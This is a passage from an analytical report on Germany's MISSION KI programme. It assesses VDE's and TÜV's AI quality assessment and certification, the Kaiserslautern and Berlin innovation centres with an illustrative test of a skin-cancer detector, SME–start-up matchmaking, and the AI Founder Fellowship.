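By February 2026 VDE was offering to help companies with the assessment. According to its *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026), VDE starts with a workshop on the standard and the customer's use case, supports the customer through the assessment, and then documents the results with them. VDE does not publish a price, but it describes only a first 30-minute consultation as free, so companies presumably pay for the rest.

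This could help a small company with no testing expertise. It does not make the result independent, because VDE helped write the standard and would be helping a paying customer meet it. VDE also advertises lower liability risks for manufacturers, without explaining how. Good records could help a company show that it had been careful, but they could also show that it knowingly sold a faulty product.

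The claim that a good report increases sales has not been publicly tested. Boffen said in March 2025 that the project was testing the standard in real applications, but he did not name any or describe the results. The use-case section of acatech's catalogue entry is empty, and VDE's page about its service lists no customers. Some companies may have used the free portal without telling anyone. But the procedure is meant to help companies stand out, so some should be advertising their results, and neither acatech nor VDE points to one that does.

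TÜV AI.Lab, a member of the consortium, has since developed a more independent alternative, a certification programme that the TÜV companies will offer jointly from 2027. TÜV-Verband announced it in November 2026 in *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. The programme's "AI Core Check" covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems below the high-risk threshold, the same market as MISSION KI's standard. A second certificate covers the risks of a particular use and includes on-site inspections, and a third covers technical tests of selected properties. TÜV-Verband named the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege as pilot partners.

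Hesse's report on the programme does not mention MISSION KI. The two could work together, with companies using the free self-assessment to prepare for a TÜV inspection. They could also compete, in which case MISSION KI's standard would be cheaper but TÜV would be more trusted. In the forsa survey, 73 percent of respondents considered voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. MISSION KI promised something close to this in 2023, but the survey does not show that anyone would pay more for a product with a seal.

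## The centres and the support for start-ups

Companies could discuss the quality of their AI in person at MISSION KI's innovation and quality centres (IQZ). The centres were set up to advise companies, develop tests for AI systems, and let the public try AI. The Kaiserslautern centre concentrated on advice and testing, and the Berlin centre on the public.

The two IQZs could check the quality of a company's system and help improve it, but they could not certify it. A certification body is normally not allowed to help build a product it examines, because it would then be judging its own advice.

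The centres also differed from the regulatory sandboxes in the EU AI Act. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests a system under the supervision of a public authority before selling it. The authority can document the work, which helps the company show that it complies with the Act. It also does not fine a company that follows its guidance in good faith. MISSION KI had no power to offer this protection from fines.

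### Kaiserslautern and the medical tests

At the launch, acatech planned a single centre. In November 2023 it called Berlin and Kaiserslautern "the first centres", which suggests that it hoped to open more, but its 2024 report mentions only two.

The Kaiserslautern centre opened in July 2024 in partnership with DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. According to DFKI's *The Innovation and Quality Centre (IQZ) Kaiserslautern*, it ran regular workshops for companies and start-ups and offered individual consulting with quality checks of specific applications. DFKI's descriptions of the centre do not give the number of companies it advised or an example of a check.

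The centre's research had its own project, described in DFKI's *TrustifAI*. DFKI lists the digital ministry as the funder and gives a grant number but no amount. This suggests that the ministry funded DFKI directly and not through acatech.

MISSION KI's quality standard was for low-risk AI, but TrustifAI concentrated on test methods for high-risk systems. DFKI chose five applications in medicine and healthcare to try them on:

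- detecting skin cancer in close-up images of the skin
- using video to identify risks before doctors insert a breathing tube for an operation
- supporting decisions about tumour treatment
- forecasting demand for ambulances and planning their use
- training therapists in outpatient psychotherapy clinics

The skin cancer and tumour systems would most likely count as high-risk under the AI Act, because they are medical devices that an outside body has to assess. The classification of the ambulance and training systems is less clear and would depend on how clinics and emergency services used them.

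DFKI's project page does not describe its test methods. The example below uses invented figures to show a common way to test a system such as the skin cancer detector.

1. The testers set the pass marks before they see any results. The system must detect at least 90 percent of cancers and raise a false alarm on no more than 20 percent of harmless moles. The second limit is necessary because a system that called every mole cancer would never miss one.
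2. They collect images that the developer did not use for training, preferably from other hospitals, with diagnoses confirmed by tissue samples.
3. They run the system on these images and count its errors.
4. They repeat the count for separate groups of patients.
5. They blur the images slightly, change the lighting or add a pen mark beside the mole, and check whether the system's answers change.

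Suppose the system stays within the limit for false alarms and produces these results for the cancers:

| Patients | Images of cancers | Cancers detected | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 180 | 170 | 94% |
| Darker skin | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| All | 200 | 184 | 92% |

The system passes overall but misses almost a third of the cancers on darker skin. Twenty images are a small sample, so the true detection rate for this group could be from about 46 to 88 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval), but even 88 percent is below the pass mark. The developer would have to add more images of darker skin to the training data, and the testers would then have to repeat the whole test, since retraining can introduce errors elsewhere.

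DFKI presented the centre at the Hannover Messe trade fair in 2025, before the trials in the five applications had begun. Its project page describes them as under way but gives no results. DFKI researchers may have published some in papers that don't mention MISSION KI. On the available evidence, TrustifAI has chosen suitable cases and begun work on them, but it has not shown that its methods catch faults that existing tests miss.

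### Berlin

Wissing, then still digital minister, opened the Berlin centre in the city's Deutsches Technikmuseum (museum of technology) on 28 January 2025, 14 months after acatech had announced it. BIFOLD, a Berlin AI research institute, gives the date in its invitation, *Opening of the Innovation and Quality Center (IQZ) for Artificial Intelligence*.

It was an exhibition of German AI products that visitors could try. They could have an app called SkinDoc examine a mole, watch software from the company brighter AI replace faces in a video, compete with an AI at recognising images, or look inside the body through mixed-reality glasses. *Mission trust*, heise online's report on the opening, describes how Wissing tried to steer a warehouse robot with a games controller and the robot rolled over. School classes could book tours and workshops.

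A more serious criticism in the same report is that the SkinDoc stand photographed the reporter's arm without any information about where the picture went. Wissing and acatech wanted the exhibition to strengthen trust in AI, but visitors should trust a medical app only if they have good reason to, and how it handles their data is an obvious thing to check. The exhibition did cover the principles of trustworthy AI, according to the Deutsches Technikmuseum's *A new guest in our museum*. Learning to ask where the photograph went would have benefited visitors more than gaining confidence in AI.

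Entry was free, and the exhibition was due to stay open every day except Monday until 21 December 2025, or about 280 days. Neither the museum's announcement nor acatech's project page has a visitor count. A count would be hard to interpret anyway, because people could walk in from neighbouring halls. The organisers would have had to question visitors before and after they saw the exhibition to find out whether it improved their understanding of AI.

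The museum had planned the exhibition only until the end of 2025, and there is no sign that it moved elsewhere. What happened to the Kaiserslautern centre is less clear. DFKI existed long before MISSION KI and can continue the research, but it has not committed to keeping the advice service open. In 2026, acatech's project page still describes both centres in the present tense, but this is weak evidence that they are still open because parts of the page are out of date. Most likely the IQZ ended as a separate service and its staff took what they had learned into other DFKI projects.

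### Matching companies with start-ups

In April 2024 acatech launched a matchmaking programme for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) that wanted to use AI but had no supplier. Finding a supplier takes work. In *Best Practices für Startup*, Frauke Goll (2024), who runs the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a non-profit that helps companies adopt AI, put the number of German AI start-ups at 687, about half of them in Berlin and Munich. She also cited a 2023 survey in which only 37 percent of SMEs actively looked for start-ups, although 74 percent of those that worked with one achieved their goals. The 74 percent figure probably makes cooperation look easier than it is, since the companies that tried it are likely to have had a suitable problem and the staff to deal with it.

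The first event took place in Heilbronn in July 2024, with SMEs from Baden-Württemberg and start-ups from across Germany. MISSION KI organised it with Goll's institute and IPAI, an AI innovation park in the city, according to *Successful matchmaking* (2024), a short account by branchly, one of the start-ups.

Goll's presentation describes her institute's matching method. It doesn't mention MISSION KI, but the method fits how branchly and Boffen described the programme. Suppose a pump manufacturer's staff spend hours a day answering the same customer questions. The organisers first hold a workshop with the manufacturer, where they ask about its plans and identify customer service as a promising use for AI. They then group it with other SMEs that have similar needs and look for start-ups that suit the group. branchly, which sells AI agents for customer communication, would be an obvious candidate.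 At the event, the manufacturer meets several start-ups one after another, in what Goll calls a "speed-dating approach", and decides which to pursue.

This saves both sides time, because one search serves several SMEs and a start-up can meet several possible customers in a day. But an SME with an unusual problem may not fit any group. The institute also searches within its own network, so it could miss a good start-up outside that network.

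Boffen told eco in March 2025 that the Heilbronn event had been a great success and had already led to "fruitful collaborations", but he did not name or count them. branchly mentioned only meetings in its account, which it published about a week after the event, too soon for a contract. Boffen also announced rounds in Bavaria for May 2025 and in North Rhine-Westphalia for June. Bavarian companies could already apply, but acatech does not appear to have published results from either round or confirmed that they took place.

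The appliedAI Institute's *European AI Startup Matchday*, which describes a similar series of events, reports that the organisers' latest events drew 45 companies and 166 start-ups and led to 12 commercial collaborations, about one for every four companies. At that rate, an event with 20 SMEs would produce about five. This is only a rough guide, because the earlier participants included large companies such as Miele and LG Electronics, which have more money for trials than most SMEs.

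Even a signed contract would not prove that a company had needed MISSION KI to find a partner. Bayern Innovativ's *Innovation through cooperation* describes a state-funded scheme that already brought SMEs and start-ups together in Bavaria, so a Bavarian company could have found a partner there or on its own. MISSION KI added an analysis of each company's AI needs, which should help most where managers do not yet know what to ask for. To measure MISSION KI's contribution, acatech could have asked applicants which suppliers they were already talking to, and a year later compared the companies it invited with similar ones it turned away.

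### The AI Founder Fellowship

MISSION KI launched the AI Founder Fellowship in November 2024 to create new start-ups, whereas matchmaking helps existing ones. Doctoral students from any discipline and any German university could apply, alone or in teams of up to three, according to DFKI's *AI "Made in Germany"*. The OECD's policy entry on MISSION KI also lists postdoctoral researchers as eligible, so acatech may have widened eligibility later. A jury from MISSION KI and acatech's network was to choose ten fellows based on their research and the innovation potential of their ideas.

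The programme was due to run from February to October 2025. It offered each fellow:

- a part-time job of up to half the normal hours, at the public-sector pay grade for staff with a master's degree
- training in business skills, including a business plan and presentations to investors
- help from "venture developers", who specialise in building digital businesses, and technical coaching from Matthias Nießner, a professor at the Technical University of Munich who has founded companies himself
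- computing power, data and other IT services worth up to €15,000

The job was the most important part of the support. Nießner argued that high barriers to founding a company and a lack of attractive opportunities drive young researchers abroad. With a half-time salary, a doctoral student could work on a business without leaving the university. The job also went beyond the non-financial help acatech had promised in November 2023.

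The fellowship evidently started. In its announcement *New Partners*, L3S, an AI research centre in Hanover, invited the fellows to apply for free, fast-track access to its high-performance computers. But neither acatech nor its partners appear to have published how many fellows completed the programme or which companies they founded. It is also unclear from DFKI's announcement whether a team of three would take up one place or three, so the ten planned places could mean as few as four projects or as many as thirty people.

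The lack of named companies is only weak evidence of failure. Nine months at half-time is about four and a half months of full-time work, which is little time to turn a research result into a business. Some fellows may have founded companies in 2026, when MISSION KI had closed and nobody was responsible for counting them.

EXIST, the federal government's long-running programme for start-ups from universities, does count the companies its participants found. The *EFT Monitoringbericht 2025 Nr.3* (2026), which covers its research transfer grants, reports 487 companies and a founding rate of just under 87 percent, with late additions for 2025 still expected. The same rate would give eight or nine companies from ten fellowship projects. That is probably too much to expect, since EXIST's participants are about 34 years old on average and many must be further along than a doctoral student. Founding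 a company is also the purpose of an EXIST grant. Registering a company is fairly easy, so sales and survival after several years would be better measures of success.

Support programmes are also often judged by how much money their start-ups raise. TU Darmstadt's *AI Startup Rising makes Hesse's AI start-ups ready for investment* (2026) reports that a programme in Hesse has supported more than 200 AI start-up teams since late 2021. By the end of 2025 they had raised over €60 million, more than ten times the public money invested. Unlike the number of teams, which measures activity, the €60 million is an outcome. But it combines further funding with private investment, and some of these teams would have found investors without the programme.

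MISSION KI's fellows might also have found support elsewhere. EXIST was open to researchers. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, has a founders' fellowship for doctoral students, but only to commercialise research done at CISPA. MISSION KI's fellowship probably mattered most to students at universities without a similar scheme.

The fairest test would compare the fellows with the applicants who came closest to selection, but ten places are too few for a clear answer. Suppose six of the ten fellows founded a company, and only three of the ten best rejected applicants did. Even if the fellowship had no effect and nine of these twenty people were going to found companies anyway, six or more of the nine would be fellows by chance nearly one time in five.
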